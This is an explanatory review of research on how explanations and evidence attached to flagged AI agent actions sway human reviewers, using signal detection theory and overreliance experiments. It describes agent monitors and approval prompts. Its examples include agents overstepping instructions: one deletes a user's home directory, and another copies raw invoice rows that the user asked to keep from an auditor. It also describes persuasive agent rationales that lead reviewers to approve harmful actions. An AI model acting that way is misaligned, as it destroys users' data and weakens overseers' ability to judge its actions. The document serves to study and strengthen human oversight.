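# How explanations and evidence attached to flagged AI agent actions affect reviewers' decisions

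## Flags, attachments and how reviewers' decisions are scored

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that can use tools to run commands, edit files, and send messages. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so many agent products stop at certain points and ask a person to allow or refuse the next step. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such approval requests in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. A request may be a single line, or it may include an explanation, a forecast, or a record of what the agent did earlier. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether this extra material helps people stop harmful agent actions without blocking harmless ones.

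### From a proposed action to a flag

Agents act through tool calls. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The model receives a description of each tool and emits a structured request to use one. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request on the user's machine and returns the result to the model, which then issues its next call. A session can include hundreds of these rounds. The harness may ask the user to approve a call before carrying it out.

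Many safety checks look only at the call itself, but others try to predict its consequences before it runs. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this second kind for agents that operate a computer. A second language model receives the state of the screen, the proposed action, the task, a set of safety rules, the last few steps and the current plan. It predicts in ordinary language what the action will change at once and how it will affect the task later on. It then lists the rules that these outcomes would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. The action may go ahead if the score is at or below a threshold. This is a simulation only in a loose sense, because no copy of the computer runs and the model only writes down what it expects. Still, the method can catch harms that a check of the call alone would miss. Chen and colleagues give the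 example of an agent that cleans up log files, which causes no problem that day but leaves a later audit with nothing to trace.

Such predictions can be wrong, and *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that they get worse the further ahead they reach. A check therefore needs a rule for forecasts that look harmless but may be unreliable. *LEASH* (2026), a system for computer-use agents, gives each action of a weaker agent an uncertainty score and passes the task to a stronger agent if the score is above a threshold. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) returns one of three verdicts (allowed, violation or unknown), and it returns "unknown" whenever its record of where the data came from is incomplete. In the cautious setting the paper tested, the system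 blocks unknown cases along with violations.

A flag is a notice that holds an agent's action for a person to decide on. That person is the reviewer, who may be the agent's own user or someone whose job is to review actions. SafePred instead sends a risky action back to the agent for another attempt, and LEASH hands the task to another machine.

A user might ask a coding agent for more disk space on a company server, and the agent might propose deleting a storage folder. The simulation predicts that the deletion will free 212 gigabytes and do nothing else. But the server also runs a nightly job, and the simulation has no access to the scheduler that starts it, so its prediction doesn't account for whether the job reads the folder. If the job does, the deletion will break it and perhaps destroy data that nobody can restore. Otherwise, the deletion is just what the user wanted. The check has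 found no harm and the predicted risk is low, but it raises a flag because the prediction is too uncertain to rule harm out.

### One flag, seven attachments

A bare flag holds a short description of the action and a request for a decision:

> The agent wants to delete an old storage folder. Allow or refuse?

Anything shown beyond this is an attachment. For the folder, the main kinds could read as follows.

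| Attachment | What the reviewer reads below the bare flag |
|---|---|
| Exact arguments | `rm -rf /srv/data/staging_old` on server build-02 |
| Predicted consequence | Deleting the folder will free 212 GB. The simulation predicts no other change. |
| Uncertainty source | The simulation has no access to the job scheduler and cannot tell whether the nightly job reads this folder. |
| Trajectory context | Step 3: the agent listed folders by size. Step 6: it searched the project's code for the folder's name and found nothing. It did not search the scheduler's settings. |
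| User's original instruction | "Free up some space on build-02. The nightly reports must keep running." |
| Monitor's reason | The check stopped this action because nobody can undo it and another program may depend on the folder. |
| Agent's rationale | "The folder has had no new files for 41 days and no code refers to it. Deleting it is the quickest safe way to free the space." |

The exact arguments are the details of the tool call, in this case a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. They show which folder the agent means, but not what is inside it or who needs it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which an agent got the path wrong and ran the same delete command on its user's home directory. A system can require approval for an exact command, but the reviewer can't see from the command alone which files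 it will delete. Zhong and colleagues give an example of a short command that is just as opaque, a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

A predicted consequence fills this gap to the extent that the prediction is right. For the folder, it correctly describes the space but omits the job, so a reviewer who reads only that line will probably approve. Including the source of uncertainty changes how much the reviewer should rely on that line and gives them a reason to check the scheduler. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) surveys many ways to compute a confidence score. Such a score can work well for triggering a flag, but a reviewer who sees "71% confident" can't tell which fact is missing or where to look for it.

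Trajectory context matters most when the proposed step looks harmless on its own. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an external auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the agent is allowed to use the tool, the user has cleared the auditor to receive files, and the file has an ordinary name. The problem is how the agent built the file, which neither a bare flag nor the exact arguments would show.

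Judging the invoice case also requires knowing what the user originally asked for, so the original instruction counts as a separate attachment. Wang and colleagues point out that whether a request to delete all `.tmp` files in a project is safe depends on the project and how its owner works, so no list of forbidden commands can settle it. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, cared about whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. Hossain and colleagues show the instruction word for word so that reviewers don't have to remember it.

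The seven attachments are not equally strong evidence. A recorder outside the agent can supply the exact arguments, the earlier steps and the user's instruction. Hossain and colleagues' monitor works this way and never uses the agent's own account of what it did. Predicted consequences are a model's guesses. An uncertainty source can be a fact about missing access, as with the scheduler, or another guess. Unlike the rest, the monitor's reason and the agent's rationale each favour a particular decision.

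### Two directions of overreliance

A reviewer's decision has four possible outcomes. Refusing a harmful action is a catch, and approving one is an unsafe approval. Refusing a harmless action is a false rejection. Approving a harmless action is a good outcome, and in most settings it is by far the most common one.

The agent proposed the action, so its rationale always favours approval. The check raised the flag, so the monitor's reason favours refusal, or at least a closer look. Overreliance means following a machine's advice when the advice is wrong, so here it can produce either kind of error. If the nightly job does read the folder, a reviewer who trusts the agent's claim that deletion is safe makes an unsafe approval. If the job reads a different folder, a reviewer who refuses because of the monitor's reason makes a false rejection, and the user's disk stays full. The monitor's reason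 leads to the wrong decision in the second case even though it is accurate, since nobody can undo the deletion and another program *may* depend on the folder.

This complicates the use of older research. In a typical experiment on AI advice, a machine recommends an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models this as telling correct advice from incorrect advice, with a separate term for the person's general readiness to accept whatever the machine recommends. Suppose an experiment finds that explanations increase that readiness for good and bad advice alike. If the explanation works like an agent's rationale, the equivalent result for flags is more approvals, including approvals of harmful actions. If it works like a monitor's reason, the equivalent result is more refusals of both harmful and harmless actions. To apply the finding that "explanations increase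 overreliance", someone designing flags therefore also needs to know whether the advice favors approval or refusal. General warnings to trust the machine less are incomplete in the same way, because they don't tell the reviewer whether to trust the agent or the monitor less.

### Telling better judgement from a stricter habit

Hossain and colleagues' main measure is the share of harmful proposals that people approve. They report it next to the share of harmless proposals that people approve, because an interface can bring harmful approvals down to zero by making people refuse everything.

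Signal detection theory offers a way to combine the two shares, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. In this theory, each flagged action raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Harmful actions raise more on average, but the two groups overlap because some harmful actions look innocent and some harmless ones look alarming. The reviewer rejects an action when suspicion passes a personal cut-off. Lowering the cut-off increases both catches and false rejections. The only way to get more catches without more false rejections is to reduce the overlap, which requires information that helps the reviewer tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

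Let H be the share of harmful actions that reviewers refuse and F the share of harmless actions that they refuse. The function z converts a share into a standard normal score, the point on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 below which that share of the curve lies. Thus z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Two measures follow:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity (d') is the difference between the average suspicion that harmful actions arouse and the average that harmless actions arouse, measured in standard deviations. When d' is 0, the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of action apart. The criterion (c) is the reviewer's cut-off for refusing an action, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. Because "yes" in this task means "refuse", a reviewer with a lower c refuses more readily, and one with a positive c leans towards approval. The sign of c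 can mean something different in other work. In *Beyond AI advice*, a negative c means that the reviewer accepts advice more readily, so they lean towards approval if the advice comes from the agent and towards refusal if it comes from the monitor.

Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of jury instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt, which change how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. An attachment to a flag can likewise change how willing reviewers are to block an action without changing how well they tell bad actions from good ones. The two need to be measured separately because a count of the bad actions reviewers catch can't show which one changed.

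In an invented example, 200 actions are flagged, of which 20 are harmful and 180 are harmless. The base rate, which is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, is therefore 10%. Comparable groups of reviewers decide on the same flags, which are presented in three versions.

| Version | Catches (of 20) | False rejections (of 180) | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare flag | 10 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
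| With attachment A | 14 | 45 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| With attachment B | 14 | 18 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

Both attachments raise the number of catches from 10 to 14, and a report that gave only this figure would rank them equal. Attachment A gets there by making reviewers refuse more of everything. Their sensitivity is no better than with the bare flag, and most of the change shows up in c. With attachment B the reviewers find four more harmful actions and block no additional harmless ones. (Their c falls too, although they are no quicker to refuse harmless actions. The midpoint from which c is measured has moved, because the two groups of actions now lie further apart.)

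Attachment A might still be worth having. With it, reviewers catch four more harmful actions but falsely reject 27 more harmless ones, which is a good trade if an unsafe approval is more than about seven times as bad as a false rejection. That is easy to believe for a folder that may hold the only copy of some data. But telling reviewers to be stricter could achieve the same result without an attachment. If reviewers who saw only a flag followed that instruction and refused a quarter of the harmless actions, a d' of 1.28 implies that they would catch between 14 and 15 of the harmful ones, which is as good as with attachment A.

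Plain accuracy is a poor measure of reviewers' decisions. Someone who approved all 200 flags without reading them would be right on 180, more than reviewers get right with no attachment (172), with A (149) or with B (176).

Both measures have weaknesses. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' is independent of the reviewer's leaning only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Testing that assumption requires graded ratings from reviewers, not just allow-or-refuse decisions, so the small gap between 1.28 and 1.20 should be disregarded. Small numbers are a more practical problem. With only 20 harmful actions, catching one more or one fewer changes the d' for attachment B by about 0.15. If reviewers catch all 20, z(H) is infinite. The common remedy is to replace a share of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of harmful actions, which gives 0.975 here.

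The base rate, meaning the share of proposals that are harmful, does not enter the formulas for d' and c, but it has a large effect on the share of refusals that are correct. With attachment B, 14 of the 32 refusals are correct, or 44%. Hossain and colleagues showed each participant six harmful and six harmless proposals. At that base rate of one half, a reviewer with the same H and F would be right in 88% of refusals. At a base rate of 1%, the figure would be 7%.

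Reviewers should adjust to this, and signal detection theory describes how. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) considers a person who decides with the help of an alarm. An alarm raises the probability that something is wrong, so the person should be more willing to treat the case as real than if the alarm had not gone off, and how much more depends on how often the alarm is right. A flag should therefore make reviewers more inclined to refuse an action even before they see any attachment, but only slightly if nearly all flagged actions turn out to be harmless.

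The base rate of harmful actions may be very low in everyday use. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, and most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The figure is only a hint, because these prompts are not flags from a simulation. It also reflects both a sensible response to rare harm and the decline in attention that follows repeated alerts, and separating the two requires checking which of the approved commands were harmful.

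## Laboratory experiments on explained AI advice

Most of what researchers know about explained machine advice comes from one kind of experiment. Participants answer a series of questions while an AI suggests an answer to each. One group sees only the suggestion, and another group also sees an explanation for it. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often when it is wrong. The second count measures overreliance. A good explanation should lower it without making people reject good advice, just as good evidence or a good explanation attached to a flagged action should help reviewers catch more bad actions without wrongly rejecting more good ones.

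### More agreement with right and wrong advice alike

In early studies, people often scored higher when the AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that these gains came from studies in which the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores, even an uninformative explanation. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as its users. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered questions from the American law school admission test. The AI's advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice, without helping them tell the two apart.

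*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) uses dual-process theory to account for the failure of explanations to help. The theory divides thinking into a fast, habitual kind and a slow, deliberate kind, and holds that people mostly use the fast kind. On this account, participants rarely study each explanation. In every case they apply the same rule of thumb about when to follow the AI, so a better explanation won't help until something makes them read it.

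The three researchers tested interfaces designed to reduce overreliance on AI suggestions. In an experiment with 199 people, participants chose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal. One interface made them choose before it showed the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. A second made them wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only on request. People who used these interfaces accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. But they disliked the interfaces, and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, although other people presumably need the help more.

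Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this idea to agents. They propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, the interface would also show them a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" To answer that about the storage folder, a reviewer would have to write something like "nothing else uses it", and may then notice that nobody has checked. This is a position paper, and it includes no experiment testing the proposal.

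The order of events is also different with an agent. Participants in the meal experiment could pick an ingredient without any help from the AI, but a reviewer can't judge a deletion before learning that the agent has proposed it. An interface could still hide the agent's rationale and the monitor's reason until the reviewer has read the command and the user's instruction and made a provisional choice. This would slow down the review of every flag, including the harmless ones.

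### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, and doubted that overreliance is a fixed weakness of human thinking. They argued that this choice is often sensible because checking takes effort, accepting the AI's answer takes almost none, and catching an error may bring little reward.

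Many earlier experiments had also made checking needlessly hard. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos describes a reading task in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Participants could check the AI by reading the passage themselves or by working through the summary and explanation. The two methods were equally demanding, and most people used neither.

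The team chose mazes because they could vary the effort of solving a maze separately from the effort of checking someone else's solution. Participants had to find the exit with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. An explanation could mark the route to the exit the AI had picked. Checking whether a marked route runs through a wall takes far less work than solving a large maze, but only a little less than solving a small one.

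Five studies, with 731 participants in all, changed different parts of this trade-off. The team first varied the difficulty of the mazes. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance as long as they made the AI's answer easy to check. Two further studies varied how hard the explanation was to use, and another varied how much money participants could earn. All of these changes affected overreliance.

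In the last study, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people valued different explanations using cognitive effort discounting, a method from research on mental effort. Participants choose between a demanding task for more money and an easier one for less, and the amount they will give up shows how much they value avoiding the effort. The results fitted the researchers' account. They concluded that explanations may have failed in some earlier experiments because they did not make checking easy enough.

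A simple inequality captures the argument, although the notation here is not the team's own. Let p be the probability, as the reviewer sees it, that the advice is wrong. Let s be the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss that the reviewer would avoid by finding it, and k the cost of the check. A reviewer who weighs these things will check when

p × s × L > k

In the storage folder example, the reviewer might see a 5% chance that the deletion will destroy something important, expect a check to find the problem nine times in ten, and need 300 minutes to repair the damage. Measured in the reviewer's time, the left side is then 0.05 × 0.9 × 300, or 13.5 minutes. With a bare flag, the reviewer has to work out what might depend on the folder and then search the server for it. That could easily take half an hour, so it isn't worth doing, and the reviewer decides on a hunch. If the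 flag includes the uncertainty source, the reviewer knows that the simulation had no access to the job scheduler. Searching the scheduler's settings for the folder's name takes perhaps two minutes, so the check is well worth doing.

The agent's rationale affects the other side of the inequality. A reviewer who believes it will think an error less likely, though checking takes just as long. If p falls from 5% to 0.5%, the left side falls to 1.35 minutes, and even the two-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. The rule is useful for flags mainly because it distinguishes attachments that make a check quicker from those that make it look unnecessary.

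The rule describes what reviewers will do, which may differ from what they should do. L is the reviewer's own loss, which may be small for someone paid to clear a queue of flags even when the company could lose a lot. The maze studies also do not refute dual-process theory. For example, the waiting interface that Buçinca and colleagues tried could have worked by forcing people to think, or by ensuring that they saved no time by agreeing immediately.

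### Easy decisions and doubtful ones

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) studied judgements that, unlike the solution to a maze, can stay doubtful however long a person looks at them. In an online experiment run from LMU Munich, participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. An AI offered its own guess. Of the 200 participants in the analysis, 97 also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against that guess.

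The researchers scored the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI to help. If a is the share of people who gave the most common answer, the score is

D = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

A score of 0 means everybody agreed, and a score of 1 means people spread their answers evenly over the five professions. The analysis used 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong. Their scores ranged from 0.1, where about 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where fewer than half did. Each participant saw five of these biographies, mixed with 14 that the AI had got right.

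On easy biographies, people with highlights agreed with wrong AI advice less often than people without them, though the team had expected no difference. Both groups agreed with wrong advice more often as difficulty rose, but the rate rose faster with highlights. On the hardest biographies, the group with highlights agreed with wrong advice more often than the other group.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The interaction between highlights and difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the wrong AI (p = .039) but not for the accuracy of people's answers (p = .118). When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, the increase in agreement caused by the AI's wrong guess did not differ significantly between people with and without highlights at any level. The harm from highlights on the hardest decisions is therefore a trend at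 most. The study showed more clearly that wrong AI guesses made people less accurate than they had been with no AI, at every level of difficulty and with or without highlights.

The analysis also leaves out the biographies on which the AI was right, so it can't show whether people became better at spotting errors on the easy cases or just more doubtful of the AI. A study of flagged actions with the same gap would report unsafe approvals but not false rejections.

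Still, the proposed mechanism is plausible. People can recognise a bad explanation if they already have a fair idea of the answer, but otherwise they have nothing to compare it with. Some questions about a flagged action resemble the mazes. For example, a reviewer can open the scheduler to check whether the nightly job reads the storage folder. It is harder to judge whether the user would mind losing some old drafts. That question is more like a doubtful biography, and an account of how the agent or the monitor reached its view won't settle it. For hard decisions, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving people material that bears on the decision itself, as a doctor might be given references to the medical literature. For the drafts, that could be the user's original instruction.

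An explanation can also make people override an AI more often without making their overrides more accurate. In an experiment described in Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted words about gender than when it highlighted words relevant to the task. They suspected gender bias, but the extra overrides were no more accurate than the others. Similarly, reviewers could refuse more actions when a monitor's reason mentions something alarming, such as an irreversible deletion, whether or not the deletion is harmful.

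In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) compared explanations with plain evidence in a job closer to a reviewer's, by asking professional fraud analysts to judge real payments. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. They were less accurate when they also saw a model's fraud score, and explanations of the score recovered only part of the lost accuracy. This is a reason to show reviewers of flagged actions the exact action and the record behind it before any machine's opinion of them.

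*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses occurred in tasks that required a decision, as a reviewer's does, and explanations made no significant difference. But the average effect of explanations could be near zero because some make checking easier while others only persuade. The pooled measure was overall performance, so the effects could also cancel out if explanations made people accept more good advice and more bad advice.

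### Explanations in fluent prose

Highlighted words and marked routes don't look much like an agent's rationale, which is written in confident prose. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that language models' solutions are not guaranteed to be correct, and that users have to use the model's own reasoning to help them decide whether to trust an answer.

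*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with a study in which people thought aloud while answering factual questions with a language model. Supporting explanations, links to sources, and inconsistencies within an explanation affected how much people relied on the model's responses. A preregistered experiment with 308 participants then varied these features. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found with older systems. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

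Both exceptions fit the checking rule. A source makes checking easier because it gives people somewhere to look, and a contradiction makes them think an error is more likely. A flag could use this by showing an agent's claims next to the record of its steps. For example, the claim "No code refers to it" is less reassuring when the log beside it shows that the agent never opened the scheduler's settings.

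More persuasive explanations don't seem to improve people's decisions. PulseAugur's *LLM narrative explanations don't boost human decision accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment that tested narrative explanations of varying persuasiveness on classification tasks. The narratives increased reliance on the AI, but people were not significantly more accurate than when they saw only the AI's prediction. The more persuasive narratives may also have made it harder to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The summary is machine-written and gives no figures, so it is only weak additional support for the better-documented result on factual questions.

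### Explained advice to reject

A monitor's reason differs from most of this advice because it supports stopping something. The nearest parallel is an experiment on screening new ideas, which Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage innovations entered in a global health competition run by MIT Solve. According to a UMass seminar notice, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners, and the advice came from GPT-4. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a recommendation to pass or reject each idea, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

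Evaluators with AI advice were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendations, especially when rejecting ideas. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the 2026 version of the study, reports agreement rates of 54% for people working alone and roughly 75% for people given advice, with or without a rationale. The rationale therefore seems to have affected which advice people followed more than how much they followed. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a press report that quotes the same version, writes that evaluators were particularly likely to follow advice to reject an idea when it came with a rationale. As a result, they rejected substantially more ideas that an expert panel wanted to advance, but also let through fewer that the panel would have rejected.

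If we treat these decisions as reviews of flagged actions and the panel's verdict as the truth, the rationale led to fewer unsafe approvals and more false rejections, as a lower criterion for rejection would. Neither summary gives the shares needed to calculate sensitivity, but the researchers found no improvement in decision quality when the rationale was added.

The versions of the study differ on how much the rationale harmed decisions. In the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI advice made better decisions than people working alone, and explanations only "may" lead people to reject more promising and unconventional ideas. According to Wright, the 2026 version reports an improvement only for advice without a rationale, and presents the rise in wrong rejections as an established result. Since the number of evaluators and the design are the same, the change presumably comes from a new analysis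 of the same decisions, so the stronger claim deserves some caution.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a still earlier version, contains a result that points the other way. When the AI advised rejecting an idea on an objective criterion, meaning one that people can measure rather than a matter of opinion, evaluators who engaged more deeply with the advice overrode it more often, especially if they had a written rationale. So a rationale about something checkable may help the minority who check it. But people who already disagreed with the AI may have read its reasons more closely, in which case the rationale did not change their minds.

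How well the finding applies to flagged agent actions depends on the reviewer. Screeners lose nothing by turning down a good idea, and saying no can feel like the safe choice. Someone assigned to review other people's agents is in much the same position. But when an agent's own user wrongly rejects an action, work they asked for stops, and an impatient user may resist a monitor's reason that a screener would have accepted.

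Okoone also lists remedies the researchers want to test, including showing reasons to accept and reasons to reject side by side. A flag with both the agent's rationale and the monitor's reason would be similar, but the screening experiment did not include such a condition.

### Long runs of trials

Another paper from the Munich group, *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* by Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), objected that experiments throughout this line of research may themselves encourage overreliance. Participants usually work through a long series of similar questions, and the tedium may make them complacent. The researchers compared several study designs and found indications that the common ones favour overreliance, but called for more work to establish how much of it comes from the design.

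Boredom and fatigue from long runs of decisions can't explain all of these results. Zhang and colleagues limited the biography experiment to 30 decisions per person to reduce this problem, and participants still followed wrong advice on the easiest cases. The idea screeners made only about 13 decisions each. Groups with and without explanations also make the same number of decisions, so that number alone can't produce a difference between them, though tired people may be more easily swayed by a persuasive text. Boredom wouldn't explain why overreliance in the maze studies depended on how hard the explanation was to use.

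For research on flags, participants' boredom is partly an advantage. Users of Claude Code also face long series of similar prompts and, by Anthropic's count, approve nearly all of them. An experiment that bores its participants may therefore resemble these users' situation better than one that tests a dozen alert volunteers.

### Error rates, stakes and participants

The AI in the biography experiment was wrong on 5 of 19 cases, or 26%. Researchers can't measure overreliance without frequent errors, but harmful actions may make up 1% of real flags or fewer. If reviewers know how rare harm is, then under the checking rule the same check is worth 26 times less when p drops from 26% to 1%. Reviewers at work might therefore not read an explanation that persuades people to look closely in the laboratory.

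The stakes differ in the opposite direction, because participants in that experiment earned only one extra penny for each correct answer. At their average pay of £8.06 an hour, a penny was worth about four and a half seconds of work, so they had almost no financial reason to study the highlights. By contrast, losing a folder can mean days of lost work. The maze study that varied payment confirms that rewards affect overreliance, but it tested only the modest sums that such experiments pay, so it doesn't show how a reviewer would behave with a company's data at risk. The one-penny bonus was also the same for every question, so the first experiment can't show how reviewers of agents trade off two kinds of error with very different consequences.

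Most participants were also members of the public answering questions that need no special training. The fraud analysts and some of the idea screeners are exceptions. A system administrator who already knows which jobs run at night could spot the problem with the storage folder from the command alone. An office worker who has asked an agent to free up space would learn almost nothing from the same command. That person may not know what a job scheduler is, so even a precise statement of what the simulation couldn't detect might not prompt them to check.

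## Experiments with clinicians on written or simulated cases

Clinicians are more like professional reviewers than most participants in laboratory experiments are. They have trained to make the decisions the AI advises on, and they know that a mistake can injure someone. Researchers usually give them written cases, each with a patient's history and test results, and ask for a diagnosis, a drug or a dose. No patient depends on the answers, so these experiments can't show how the same people respond to alerts on a busy ward.

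### Prescribing questions for medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 medical students at a large Chinese teaching hospital. Each student answered 15 exam questions, for a total of 3,855 paid decisions. Every question asked which of five drugs to prescribe, though the paper calls the decisions diagnoses. The advice came from GPT-4o, a language model that was right on 73.4% of the questions in the exam bank. Without help, the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions.

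On every question, students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw the AI's advice, and then divided the points again. They earned more for putting points on the right drug, under a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates. The experiment randomized whether a student's advice included an explanation and whether it named one drug or gave probabilities for two.

One question described a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and high blood fats. The AI gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation repeated his test results, compared them with recommended limits and described what each drug does. A student could check the test results against the case, but needed to know the treatment guidelines to judge whether the conclusion followed.

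The team measured accuracy as the share of points that students finally put on the right drug.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

*AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated and apparently earlier draft by the same team, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 in its abstract but 6.3 and 4.9 in its main table, so the larger figures are the ones to use.

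Most of the effect of wrong advice occurred even without an explanation. Students who had chosen the right drug before they saw wrong advice had put about 80% of their points on it, according to the draft. They left 35.7% there after unexplained advice and 21.3% after explained advice. This casts doubt on the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Every student did that, in more detail than any reviewer is likely to, and those who had been right still moved most of their points elsewhere. The experiment had no group that skipped this step, so recording a view first may still have helped a little.

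Showing probabilities did not solve the problem either. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 3.1 points if the advice named a single drug and by 6.6 points if it gave probabilities. Khanna and colleagues conclude that a persuasive explanation makes people falsely certain even when the AI states its doubt. However, the difference between the two losses is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities with an explanation still put more points on the right drug (11.6%) than students who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (7.3%). The explanation may have reduced the benefit of showing doubt, but it did not eliminate it.

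### How far the students overtrusted the advice

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, offers a way to measure whether students gave the advice too much weight. Let p be the probability that a student gives a drug before learning that the AI recommends it, q the probability afterwards, and m the AI's accuracy. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, then

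q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × [4m / (1 − m)]

A student who starts at 30% and knows that the AI is right 73.4% of the time should end at about 83%. The formula also works backwards. A student who moves from 30% to 93% is treating the AI as if it were about 89% accurate, and the team calls this figure the implied accuracy. (The paper's own example, a move from 30% to 85%, contains a slip: it puts the implied accuracy at about 85%, but the formula gives 77%.)

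With explanations, the average implied accuracy was 88.2% when the advice was right and 79.2% when it was wrong, which is 15.2 and 6.2 points above the 73% that the team used as the true figure. Students who saw no explanations already treated right advice as 83.9% accurate and wrong advice as 75.8% accurate, so explanations added 4.3 points for right advice and about 3 for wrong advice.

Those two increases are similar, which Khanna and colleagues attribute to the AI writing its reasons from the case alone, without access to the right answer. Its reasons for a wrong drug therefore read just as well as its reasons for the right one. In the team's model, an explanation multiplies the weight on the recommended drug by exp(λr), whether or not the drug is right. Here r is how good the explanation seems, and λ is how easily explanations sway the reader. An agent's rationale should affect reviewers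 in the same way, since the same kind of model writes it without information that the action is harmful.

The 15.2 points probably overstate the students' mistake. According to the instructions in the draft, the researchers told them only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so a guess of 80% was reasonable. The formula also assumes that an explanation gives students no information, but a student who checks the reasons and finds them sound should change their judgment more than the formula allows.

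The paper also claims that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong, because explanations increased the size of their revisions more when the AI was wrong. But students who already favour the right drug can't move much further towards it when the AI agrees with them. The gap in implied accuracy between right and wrong advice barely changed, from 8.1 points without explanations to 9.0 with them. It looks more like explanations made students readier to follow the AI in general than worse at judging its advice, much as Bansal and colleagues found with reviews and law school questions.

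### How accurate the advice must be

Since the AI was right on most questions, explanations helped overall. The net effect, which the team also reports, is

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 3.3 percentage points

The paper doesn't give the accuracy above which explaining advice helps more than it harms, but this can be estimated. If the gain and the loss stayed constant as accuracy changed, they would cancel out at an accuracy of 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%. With the figures in the draft's abstract, they would cancel out at 52%, and the net effect would be only 1.9 points.

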